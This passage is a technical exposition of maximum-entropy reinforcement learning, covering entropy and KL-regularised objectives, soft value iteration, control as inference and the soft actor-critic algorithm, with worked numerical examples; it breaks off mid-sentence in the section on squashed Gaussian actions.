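# Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning and entropy as the overarching objective of behaviour

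## The basic concepts of reward, policy and entropy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a robot, a game player, a simulated animal) acts step by step in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent also scores for randomness in its choice of actions, and entropy is the standard measure of that randomness. A group around Rubén Moreno-Bote at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona drops the reward entirely and proposes that varied action is itself the goal of behaviour.

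Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* with two versions of the Ant, a four-legged virtual robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo. One ant was rewarded in proportion to its speed towards the right, and over training it settled on the single strategy of running right. The other was rewarded only for varied action, and it walked, jumped, turned and spun. For both ants, the episode ended if the torso touched the ground. The comparison is more an illustration than a test, since any competent learner will run right if that is all that earns reward. The second ant's behaviour is what needs explaining, because its movements were more organised than twitching even though it had no task.

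Entropy can play two roles in such a system. It can be a regulariser, a term that a designer adds to the objective to improve learning or the solution, while the purpose stays in the reward. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), which presents the best-known algorithm of this kind, gives stability and exploration as the reasons for its entropy term. As the weight on entropy, called the temperature, goes to zero, the objective becomes the ordinary reward objective. Entropy can also be the purpose itself, in which case food, for example, matters because a starved animal can no longer act. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) calls this proposal the maximum occupancy principle. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) says it inverts the traditional picture,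 in which curiosity evolved to serve reward.

Both roles can share one formula, a sum of reward and weighted entropy. Removing the entropy term leaves an ordinary reward-maximisation task, while removing the reward term leaves the problem of maximising entropy. Whether the solution to that second problem resembles animal behaviour is an empirical question. The disagreement is over which term is dispensable, and the algebra alone can't settle it.

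### Markov decision processes and value

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions for each state, transition probabilities $p(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, the earlier history doesn't help predict what happens next. Whoever builds the model has to choose states for which this is true. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) gives the example of a robot whose state is its current camera image. The robot may be moving at different velocities when it records two identical images, so the same action can lead to different places.

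A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A deterministic policy puts all the probability on one action per state.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview*, works through a corridor of five cells. The two end cells are terminal, which means that the interaction stops there. The agent can step up or down, and it earns a reward of 1 on entering the bottom cell and 0 otherwise. Number the three inner cells 1, 2 and 3 from the top. The return is the discounted sum of rewards,

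$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

so with $\gamma = 0.9$ an agent that starts in cell 1 and walks straight down collects 0, 0, 1 and has a return of 0.81. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and cells 1 and 2 are worth nothing. With $\gamma = 1$ delay costs nothing at all, and then in cell 2 stepping up is as good as stepping down, because the agent can always come back.

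The value $V_\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Since a return is one reward plus a discounted return from the next state, values satisfy a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big].$$

The bracket is the action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$, the expected return from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. For the best possible policy a maximum over actions replaces the average:

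$$V^*(s) = \max_a \Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

In the corridor, we can solve this equation by working backwards from the goal. Cell 3 is worth 1, cell 2 is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and cell 1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Stepping up from cell 2 would be worth 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729. In larger problems, a program starts from any guess for the values and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge.

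### Why a reward maximiser never needs randomness

The best policy in the corridor is deterministic, and the same holds far more generally. A state's value is the average of its action values, weighted by the policy's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Suppose the agent in cell 2 steps down with probability 0.7 and up with probability 0.3, then plays perfectly. Its expected return is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.729 = 0.849, which is less than the 0.9 it gets by always stepping down. Moving all the probability onto the best action never lowers the value. Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning: Theory and Algorithms*, prove that every discounted MDP with finitely many actions has a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state and is optimal from every starting state, even among policies that act randomly or use the entire history.

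The theorem guarantees at least one deterministic optimal policy but doesn't rule out stochastic ones. In the corridor with $\gamma = 1$, an agent that tosses a coin in cell 2 still reaches the goal with certainty, so it is optimal too. Moreno-Bote and colleagues therefore claim more than the theorem alone proves when they write that reward maximisation makes behaviour collapse to a deterministic policy after enough learning, although exact ties between actions are rare in a rich task. A deterministic policy can also produce intricate movement. The running ant changes its leg forces with every change of posture, but it always applies the same forces in the same posture.

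The proof assumes that the reward for an action does not depend on how probable the policy makes that action, and an entropy bonus violates this assumption.

### Entropy and KL divergence

An event of probability $p$ has surprise $-\ln p$, so rare events score high and certain events score zero. Entropy is the average surprise. For a policy in state $s$ it is

$$H(A|s) = -\sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln \pi(a|s),$$

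and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A fair choice between two actions has an entropy of $\ln 2$ = 0.693 nats. A 90/10 choice has 0.325: the common action has a surprise of only 0.105, and the rare one, with 2.303, comes up one time in ten. A certain choice has zero. An even choice among $n$ actions has $\ln n$, the most that $n$ actions allow, which is 1.386 for four actions and 2.197 for nine.

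If a state has two actions that both lead straight back to it and give no reward, every policy is equally good for an ordinary reward maximiser. When the action entropy is added to the reward, the best policy is to choose each action with probability 1/2, which earns 0.693 nats at each step. If this continues forever with $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total is 0.693 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.93, compared with zero for a deterministic policy.

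The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares two distributions over the same options:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}.$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. In reinforcement learning, $\pi_0$ is usually a default policy, and the KL divergence is the penalty for departing from it. The divergence of a 90/10 choice from a fair default is 0.368 nats. The order matters, since the divergence of a fair choice from a 90/10 default is 0.511 nats. If the policy gives any probability to an action that the default rules out, the divergence is infinite.

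For an even default over $n$ actions, the divergence equals $\ln n - H(A|s)$, which is why 0.368 is also 0.693 minus 0.325. If every state offers the same number of actions, penalising this divergence and rewarding entropy differ by a constant and produce the same behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues stress that the two are not equivalent if the number varies. An even choice has 2.197 nats of entropy in a state with nine actions and 0.693 in a state with two, but its KL penalty is zero in both. An entropy maximiser therefore has a reason to go where it has more options, which the KL penalty does not provide.

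### Three entropies in one gridworld

Action entropy is only one of the quantities researchers mean when they write about entropy and behaviour. Three matter here, and a small gridworld shows how they differ. The gridworld has four cells in a two-by-two square and a separate fifth cell walled in on all sides. The agent has four commands (up, down, left, right), and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. The floor is either dry, so commands always work, or slippery in the way Bista describes, where the agent goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1.

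Transition entropy, $H(S'|s,a)$, measures how uncertain the next state is once the state and action are given. State-visitation entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its time over the states in the long run. The values for four kinds of behaviour, in nats, are:

| Behaviour | Action entropy | Transition entropy | State-visitation entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling the square, dry floor | 0 | 0 | 1.386 |
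| Random commands in the square, dry floor | 1.386 | 0 | 1.386 |
| Random commands in the sealed cell | 1.386 | 0 | 0 |
| Circling the square, slippery floor | 0 | 0.639 | 1.386 |

The circling agent covers the square perfectly without making any random choices. The agent in the sealed cell chooses its actions as randomly as possible but goes nowhere. On the slippery floor, the policy is deterministic, and the path is unpredictable only because of the floor.

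Moreno-Bote's group builds its objective from action and transition entropy. With an action weight $\alpha$ and a transition weight $\beta$, step $t$ contributes

$$h_t = \beta H(S'|s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(A|s_t).$$

The action-state path entropy from a state $s$ is the expected discounted total of these contributions,

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[h_0 + \gamma h_1 + \gamma^2 h_2 + \dots \,\big|\, s_0 = s\big].$$

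It has the same form as an ordinary value function, with entropies in place of rewards, and so it obeys a Bellman equation as well. (The letters are those of the 2024 paper. The 2026 review fixes the action weight at one and writes $\alpha$ for the transition weight, which invites confusion.)

Path entropy does not measure coverage. An agent that circles on the dry floor has a path entropy of zero, although it visits every cell equally often. An agent that chooses commands at random on the dry floor has the same path entropy in the square as in the sealed cell, 13.86 nats at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 1$, as long as the modeller lists four commands as available in the cell. If the modeller lists only "stay", the cell has a value of zero and the agent will avoid it.

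A separate line of work aims for coverage. Hazan and colleagues, in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018), gave an algorithm for finding a policy that visits states as evenly as possible without external reward. Adamczyk and Kamoski (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, pursue the same goal for the steady-state distribution, the long-run share of time in each state. Papers define visitation entropy differently. *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2023) distinguishes it from the entropy of whole trajectories and calculates it by adding up the entropy of the agent's location at each time step. The circling agent then has zero visitation entropy, because its known starting state determines its location at every later step. Grytskyy, Ramírez-Ruiz and Moreno-Bote (2023), in *A general Markov decision process formalism for action-state entropy-regularized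 reward maximization*, instead average visits over time before taking the entropy, which gives the agent the full 1.386. Their formula also has an $\alpha$ and a $\beta$, but there $\beta$ multiplies visitation entropy.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

Moreno-Bote's group often describes its agents as having no extrinsic reward, using "extrinsic" in a technical sense. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call a reward intrinsic if it depends on the policy or on the transition probabilities. All other rewards are extrinsic. They are functions of state and action that stay the same while the agent improves its policy or learns how its environment works. The reward $-\ln \pi(a|s)$ is intrinsic because it shrinks as the agent takes the action more often. Sugar in the mouth and electrical stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, a reward centre deep in the brain, are both extrinsic, though they act inside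 the body.

The group's distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic reward differs from everyday usage, in which a motive is intrinsic when someone does a thing for its own sake. It also differs from Murphy's, which applies "intrinsic reward" to a family of methods that encourage behaviour without an external signal, such as a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried. A pianist who plays purely for pleasure is intrinsically motivated in the ordinary sense, but if a modeller represents that pleasure as a fixed positive number for the state "playing the piano", it is extrinsic under the group's definition. A fixed reward of 1 for each step of staying alive is extrinsic too. "No extrinsic reward" therefore means only that there is no fixed payoff table, and the designer may still have built a great deal into the states, the actions and the terminal states.

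The group's two definitions differ slightly. The 2026 review distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic reward only by whether it depends on the policy. Under that definition, the surprise of a transition, $-\ln p(s'|s,a)$, would be extrinsic, because the transition probabilities belong to the environment. The 2024 definition avoids this by naming the transition probabilities.

Unlike transition entropy, action entropy cannot be rewritten as an extrinsic reward, because by the theorem above no fixed reward can make a random policy strictly better than every deterministic one. Once the transition probabilities are known, $H(S'|s,a)$ is a fixed number for each state and action, so an agent that maximised transition entropy alone would be an ordinary reward maximiser with a deterministic optimal policy. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues exclude that case by requiring the action weight $\alpha$ to be positive.

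## How adding entropy to reward changes the optimal policy

The maximum-entropy objective adds the policy's action entropy to the reward at every step, weighted by the temperature $\alpha$:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(A|s_t)\big)\Big].$$

The objective counts future entropy as well as present entropy, so an agent can gain by giving up some reward now to reach a state where it can vary its actions later. *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies* (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017) contrasts this with Boltzmann exploration, an older technique in which the agent randomises its current choice without planning for future entropy.

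### The softmax policy and the soft Bellman equation

Suppose the agent already knows $Q(s,a)$, which here means the reward for action $a$ plus the discounted soft value of wherever the action leads. In state $s$ it must then choose probabilities that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\big[Q(s,a) - \alpha\ln\pi(a|s)\big].$$

To solve this, define

$$V(s) = \alpha\ln\sum_a \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big), \qquad \pi^*(a|s) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

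The definition of $V$ ensures that the probabilities $\pi^*$ add up to one. Rearranging the second definition gives $Q(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha\ln\pi^*(a|s)$, and putting this into the sum turns it into

$$V(s) - \alpha D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

$V(s)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term vanishes only if $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and $V(s)$ is the value it achieves. The policy $\pi^*$ is a softmax, so the agent takes an action $e \approx 2.7$ times less often than one whose value is higher by $\alpha$. The expression for $V$ is a log-sum-exp.

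The values still have to be consistent from one state to the next, and the soft Bellman equation expresses this:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

Adding entropy to the reward replaces the maximum over actions in the ordinary Bellman equation for the best policy with a log-sum-exp and leaves the rest unchanged. Soft value iteration solves the new equation by repeated substitution, as in ordinary value iteration, computing $V$ from $Q$ and then a new $Q$ from $V$.

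This converges because each pass brings any two guesses for $Q$ closer together. If the guesses differ by at most $\varepsilon$ anywhere, the resulting versions of $V$ also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, because adding $\varepsilon$ to every action value raises the log-sum-exp by exactly $\varepsilon$, and raising any single action value never lowers it. The discount then shrinks the gap to at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so all guesses converge on a single solution, as they do without entropy. At $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes reduce any initial error to less than 1% of its size. Haarnoja and colleagues give this proof and also show that replacing a policy with the softmax of its own soft action values produces a policy that is at least as good everywhere.

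In the five-cell corridor of the previous section, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the soft values of the three inner cells from the top are 0.842, 0.935 and 1.019, compared with 0.81, 0.9 and 1 without entropy. In the middle cell, the agent steps towards the goal with probability 0.83. In the top inner cell, where a step up would end the episode with nothing, it steps up only about twice in 10,000 visits. The agent therefore acts randomly mostly where a step away from the goal loses little reward.

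### What the temperature does

For $n$ actions, the log-sum-exp is at least the largest action value and at most $\alpha\ln n$ above it. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, it approaches the ordinary maximum, and the softmax puts all its probability on the best action (or divides it among tied ones). At temperature $\alpha$, the maximum-entropy policy loses at most $\alpha\ln n/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted reward compared with the best deterministic policy. It must score at least as well as that policy on the combined objective, so its weighted entropy has to make up for any lost reward, and the discounted total of that entropy cannot exceed this bound.

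This limit can be high. At $\alpha = 1$ in the corridor, an agent next to the goal steps away from it 93% of the time, because reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 once and ends the episode, while each even choice between two steps earns an entropy bonus of 0.693 nats.

As $\alpha$ goes to infinity, the reward becomes negligible and only entropy matters. The agent then favours actions that lead to more future entropy, rather than choosing evenly in every state, because the entropy term in the action values also grows with $\alpha$. In the corridor, an agent in this limit steps from an inner cell into the neighbouring terminal cell only 3% of the time, because the terminal cell offers no further choices.

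The same effect appears in a simpler problem. An agent chooses between two branches, with no discounting. One branch leads to a state with a single action that pays 1. The other leads to a state with three actions that pay 0.5 each. The soft value of the first state is 1 at every temperature, and the soft value of the second is

$$\alpha\ln\big(3e^{0.5/\alpha}\big) = 0.5 + \alpha\ln 3.$$

The three-action state is worth 0.61 at $\alpha = 0.1$ and 1.60 at $\alpha = 1$. The agent prefers the single-action state when $\alpha$ is below $0.5/\ln 3 \approx 0.455$ and the three-action state when it is above. The objective therefore rewards having more actions to choose from, even if they all have the same effect, as with the four commands in the sealed cell of the previous section.

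### Penalising distance from a default policy

A closely related objective replaces the entropy bonus with a penalty for departing from a default policy $\pi_0$. At each step the agent receives

$$r(s,a) - \lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight on the penalty. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* (2021) uses this form and treats the KL term as a cost of control. The derivation goes through as before and gives

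$$V(s) = \lambda\ln\sum_a \pi_0(a|s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big), \qquad \pi^*(a|s) \propto \pi_0(a|s)\exp\!\Big(\frac{Q(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

With a small $\lambda$ the agent maximises reward, and with a very large one it follows the default.

If the default is an even choice in every state, the three-action state is worth 0.5 at every value of $\lambda$, because the factor of 1/3 in $\pi_0$ cancels the bonus for having three options. The probability of taking the three-action branch is then:

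| Weight ($\alpha$ or $\lambda$) | Entropy bonus | KL penalty, even default |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 0.7% |
| 0.455 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 65% | 38% |
| Infinite | 75% | 50% |

The KL-penalised agent takes the worse branch only through randomness and never favours it.

We can also write the penalty as an entropy bonus plus an extra reward, since $-\lambda D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$ equals $\lambda H(A|s)$ plus the average of $\lambda\ln\pi_0(a|s)$. KL-regularised control is therefore maximum-entropy control in which the default policy supplies part of the reward. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated lander from a supervisor's emergency stops, which occurred when it descended too fast near the ground. An earlier method, which uses an entropy bonus, learned to avoid the stops by staying away from the ground.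 Their own method, which penalised distance from a partly competent earlier policy, learned to land. Unlike an entropy bonus, a sensible default policy contains some information about which of the permitted behaviours the designer wanted.

### Three routes to the same equations

The KL version is the older of the two in this line of work. In 2006 Todorov, in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, was looking for control problems that a computer could solve with linear algebra. In an ordinary MDP the Bellman equation contains a maximum over actions, which is not a linear operation. Todorov let the controller choose the probabilities of the next state directly, starting from an uncontrolled random process with probabilities $p(s'|s)$. The controller pays a cost $q(s)$ for being in a state and a KL penalty for changing the probabilities. If $v(s)$ is the lowest expected total cost from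 a state and $z(s) = e^{-v(s)}$, the Bellman equation becomes

$$z(s) = e^{-q(s)}\sum_{s'}p(s'|s)\,z(s'),$$

which is linear in $z$. The exponential undoes the logarithm in the log-sum-exp.

Todorov used this to find shortest paths. The uncontrolled process is a random walk on a graph, each step costs a fixed amount, and dividing the solution by that amount approximates the number of steps to the destination. With a step cost of 50, much larger than the KL penalty, the rounded answers on a test grid matched the exact shortest path lengths. Z-learning, a learning rule based on the linear equation, was as fast as standard Q-learning on a small grid and faster on a larger one. The problem is linear because the controller is assumed to choose the next-state probabilities freely. This is the main restriction, since few real controllers can do so. Discounting makes the equation nonlinear again,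 although Todorov found that repeated substitution still converged quickly. Todorov's 2009 follow-up, *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, related the discrete problem to one with continuous states and controls.

Brian Ziebart's group at Carnegie Mellon University arrived at the entropy version while working on a different problem, inferring what someone wants from how they act. An observer records a person's behaviour, summarises it by totals (such as how far a pilot's helicopter drifted from its hovering point) and looks for a policy that reproduces them. People are imperfect, so usually no optimal policy matches the totals, but many random policies do. In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) choose the matching policy with the highest entropy. "Causal" means that each action's probability may depend on the states so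 far but not on future ones, which the person could not have known. The solution is the softmax policy with the soft Bellman equation, including the plain average over next states.

Here the entropy represents the observer's ignorance, and Ziebart and colleagues do not claim that the person values randomness. They justify maximising it with a guarantee that, among all policies that fit the recorded totals, theirs has the smallest worst-case prediction error, measured by how surprising the person's actual choices are under the policy. To test the method, they generated five imperfect hovering flights in a helicopter simulator and inferred the costs behind them. A controller optimised for the inferred costs did at least as well on the true costs as the demonstrated flights. A competing method did poorly because no optimal flight could match the demonstrations.

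In soft Q-learning, Haarnoja and colleagues added entropy to the agent's objective and applied the equations to continuous movement. With continuous actions, the sum in the log-sum-exp becomes an integral that is too hard to compute exactly, so they used neural networks to estimate the values and to draw actions. In this 2017 work, entropy was still a means to better learning. A robot that has learned many ways to move forward can later specialise in running or bounding, and it is less likely to commit early to a poor solution.

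### Choosing actions by inferring them

Researchers have also derived the maximum-entropy policy from probability theory alone, and this derivation can make the entropy term look less like a design choice. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account. Each time step gets an invented yes-or-no variable that records whether the step was "optimal". The probability of a yes is $e^{r(s,a)}$, with rewards shifted so that none is positive. (Dividing the rewards by $\alpha$ brings the temperature back in.) The agent then asks which actions it probably took, given a yes at every step. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a whole trajectory $\tau$ is

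$$p(\tau\,|\,\text{all optimal}) \propto p(s_0)\prod_t p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)\,\exp\Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big).$$

In the problem with two branches, subtracting 1 from each reward leaves 0 for the single action and −0.5 for each of the three. The single action's trajectory then has weight $e^0 = 1$, and the other three each have weight $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$. The three-action branch has 1.82 of the total weight of 2.82, or 65%, the same probability as under the softmax policy at $\alpha = 1$. The soft value of a state is the logarithm of the probability of success from that state onward.

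The result depends on weighting every trajectory equally before considering rewards. If we instead start from an agent that chooses evenly in each state, each of the three actions begins with a third of its branch's probability, and inference gives 38%, as the KL penalty did. *Decision, Inference, and Information* (2025) builds this kind of starting policy into the model. Levine admits that the exponential form may look arbitrary at first and defends it by the solution it leads to. The inference argument therefore can't show that an agent ought to value entropy, because someone who wanted a different objective could choose different starting weights or a different formula for success.

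### The problem of luck

The match with the maximum-entropy objective is exact only if actions have certain outcomes. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −2, while a risky one leads with equal probability to a reward of 0 or −10. The risky action's expected reward is −5. But inferring actions from success gives it a value of

$$\ln\big(0.5\,e^{0} + 0.5\,e^{-10}\big) = -0.69,$$

and the agent takes the risk 79% of the time. If the agent took the risky action and succeeded, then it was almost certainly lucky: given success, the probability of the bad outcome is about 1 in 22,000. Conditioning on success changes the odds of the coin as well as the choice of action. In general, the naive method replaces the average of $V(s')$ in the soft Bellman equation with $\ln\mathbb{E}[e^{V(s')}]$, in which one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones. As Levine puts it, the agent assumes that it has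 some control over the environment's randomness.

The repair is to search only among trajectory distributions that the agent can actually produce, those with the true transition probabilities and some policy $\pi$. The agent picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the distribution given success. The transition probabilities then appear on both sides and cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \ln\pi(a_t|s_t)\Big]$$

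to maximise, up to a constant. This is the maximum-entropy objective with $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting. (A discount is equivalent to a probability of $1-\gamma$ at each step of falling into a terminal state with no reward.) Statisticians call this approach variational inference, and the expression is a lower bound on the log probability of success. In the example, the risky action's value returns to −5 and the agent takes it 5% of the time.

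Levine concedes that fixing the transition probabilities by hand is "a bit unsatisfying" because it departs from plain inference. Ziebart's group avoided this problem eight years earlier by not letting future states inform present actions. In a random environment, then, the maximum-entropy policy solves an inference problem only with the added constraint that the agent can't change the transition probabilities.

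### Uncertainty about the environment

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the rewards and transition probabilities, but a learning agent doesn't know them. In *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) object that the inference framework ignores this uncertainty. It calculates the "probability of being optimal" from estimated rewards without accounting for how sure the agent is of those estimates.

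The paper's simplest example has $N$ actions and one step per episode. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and actions 3 to $N$ give slightly less. Action 2 always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the agent doesn't know which. If many episodes remain, the agent should try action 2 once. Compared with knowing its reward in advance, this loses at most 3 in reward, and 1.5 on average. But the expected reward of action 2 is 0, so a softmax agent treats it as a bad action. Suppose there are 100 actions, and actions 3 to 100 each give 0.001 less than action 1. The agent then tries action 2 about once in 270 episodes at a temperature of 1, and about once in 2.2 million at a temperature of 0.1. At a very high temperature, it chooses almost evenly among the actions, but still takes about 100 episodes to learn the reward of action 2.

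O'Donoghue and colleagues saw the same weakness in DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and finds the reward only if it moves right every time, with a small penalty per move. Soft Q-learning scaled badly as the grid grew, both with a table of values and with a neural network. Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one possible environment from its beliefs and acts optimally in it for an episode, scaled well. So did K-learning, which keeps the softmax but adds a bonus for actions the agent has seldom tried and adjusts the temperature on a schedule. O'Donoghue and colleagues accept that maximum-entropy methods perform very well where exploration isn't the main difficulty. Their criticism undermines the idea that the entropy term handles exploration in an unknown environment, but it doesn't challenge the objective when the environment is known.

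Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, follow this up with a chain of states. At each one, the agent can leave for a state with no reward or continue for a tiny negative reward. The last state gives a reward of either 1 or −1, with equal probability, and a single visit would reveal which. They calculate that soft Q-learning continues with probability 1/2 at each state, so it reaches the end of a 20-state chain about once in 524,000 episodes. Their algorithm, VAPOR, approximates the probability that each state and action lies on the truly optimal path, and it reaches the end in the first episode.

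The figure of 1/2 holds if the agent still has two actions per step after it leaves the chain, as in the paper's formal setup, where every state has the same set of actions. Future entropy is then the same whether the agent continues or leaves. If leaving instead leads to a terminal state with a single action, continuing keeps more choices open. There are 20 possible trajectories with nearly equal expected reward, and under the soft Bellman equation with a temperature of 1, the agent spreads its probability almost evenly over them, so it reaches the end about once in 20 episodes. The reward in the last state is still not the reason it continues. If the state outside the chain offered three actions per step, the agent would reach the end even less often than if it tossed a coin at each step to decide whether to continue.

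## Soft actor-critic and the algorithms built on it

Soft value iteration needs a table of states, a sum over all actions and known transition probabilities. None of these is available for a walking robot, because its joint angles and motor commands vary continuously and the effects of a command can be learned only by trying it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) replaces the table with neural networks and the probabilities with recorded experience. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues) introduced the algorithm in January 2018. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* simplified it that December and added automatic temperature tuning.

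In the December version, one network, the actor, represents the policy, and two others, the critics, each estimate the soft action value $Q(s,a)$ for the actor's current policy. The critic in soft Q-learning is instead trained to estimate the values of the optimal policy directly.

### One training step

As the robot acts, the program stores each transition (state $s$, action $a$, reward $r$, next state $s'$) in a replay buffer that holds up to a million. After every action, it draws 256 stored transitions at random and updates all the networks once. SAC is an off-policy algorithm because it reuses old experience. On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) need fresh experience for nearly every update, and collecting it on a physical robot is slow.

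For each transition, the program first computes a target for the critics:

$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,2} Q_{\bar\theta_j}(s',a') - \alpha\ln\pi(a'|s')\Big], \qquad a'\sim\pi(\cdot|s').$$

This is a one-sample estimate of the right-hand side of the soft Bellman equation. The reward and next state come from the buffer and stay valid however old they are, because they depend only on the environment. The next action $a'$ has to come from the current actor, because the policy may have changed since the transition was recorded. If $s'$ is terminal, the target is just $r$.

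Suppose $r = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the two critics value the next action at 50 and 52, and its log-density is 1.5. The target is then 1 + 0.99 × (50 − 0.3) = 50.2. Each critic takes a gradient step that reduces its squared error,

$$J_Q(\theta_j) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\big(Q_{\theta_j}(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big].$$

Using the smaller of the two values counteracts overestimation, which arises because the actor favours actions with high estimates, and some estimates are high only by mistake. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. If the actor picks the action with the higher estimate, that estimate averages 10.5. If it instead compares the lower of two independent estimates for each action, the average is 9.875, so a small underestimate replaces a larger overestimate. The method comes from TD3, a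 deterministic algorithm of the same year. In the January paper, Haarnoja and colleagues report that with one critic SAC could learn to control even a simulated humanoid, but that two made training much faster on the harder tasks.

The actor comes next. For continuous actions, the softmax policy of the previous section becomes a Boltzmann distribution, with a density proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$. The actor can't copy it exactly, because the actor can only produce distributions of a fixed type, so the program reduces the KL divergence from the actor's policy to the Boltzmann distribution. The integral that normalises the Boltzmann distribution doesn't depend on the actor and drops out. Multiplying by $\alpha$ leaves

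$$J_\pi(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi_\phi}\Big[\alpha\ln\pi_\phi(a|s) - \min_{j=1,2}Q_{\theta_j}(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the replay buffer.

The exact softmax update never makes the policy worse, and both 2018 papers extend this guarantee to actors restricted to a fixed type of policy. The proof assumes that the critic is exact, the number of actions is finite and the update finds the permitted policy closest to the Boltzmann distribution in every state. The old policy was also permitted, so the new one is at least as close to that distribution. Repeating the update leads to the best permitted policy. SAC takes one small gradient step at a time and uses inexact critics and continuous actions, so the proof motivates the algorithm but does not apply to it.

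Finally, the program updates the target networks, the slow-moving copies of the critics marked by bars in the formula for $y$:

$$\bar\theta_j \leftarrow 0.005\,\theta_j + 0.995\,\bar\theta_j.$$

When a critic changes, its copy takes about 138 updates to reflect half of the change. Without the copies, each critic would be trained toward a target that shifted with its own latest update. On the simulated Ant, faster copying could make training unstable, and slower copying delayed learning.

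### Squashed Gaussian actions

For each state, the SAC actor outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ for every action dimension. The program draws standard normal noise $\varepsilon$ and sends the robot

$$a = \tanh(u), \qquad u = \mu(s)+\sigma(s)\,\varepsilon.$$

The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, as motors have limits.

Writing the action as a function of separate noise $\varepsilon$ is called the reparameterisation trick. The distribution of $\varepsilon$ doesn't depend on the network, so the program can hold the noise fixed and differentiate the loss through the critic and the action. The resulting gradient gives the direction in which the actor should shift an action. An older technique, the likelihood-ratio estimator, uses only the critic's value at the sampled action and makes high-scoring actions more probable.

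The difference in precision can be large. If $Q(a) = -a^2$ and the actor is an unsquashed Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the expected value changes with the mean at a rate of −2. Single-sample estimates from the reparameterisation trick scatter around −2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, compared with 10.7 for the likelihood-ratio estimator. Subtracting a baseline of −1 from the critic's value lowers the likelihood-ratio estimator's standard deviation to 2.9.

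Squashing changes the density, and the entropy term needs the density of the squashed action. The correction is

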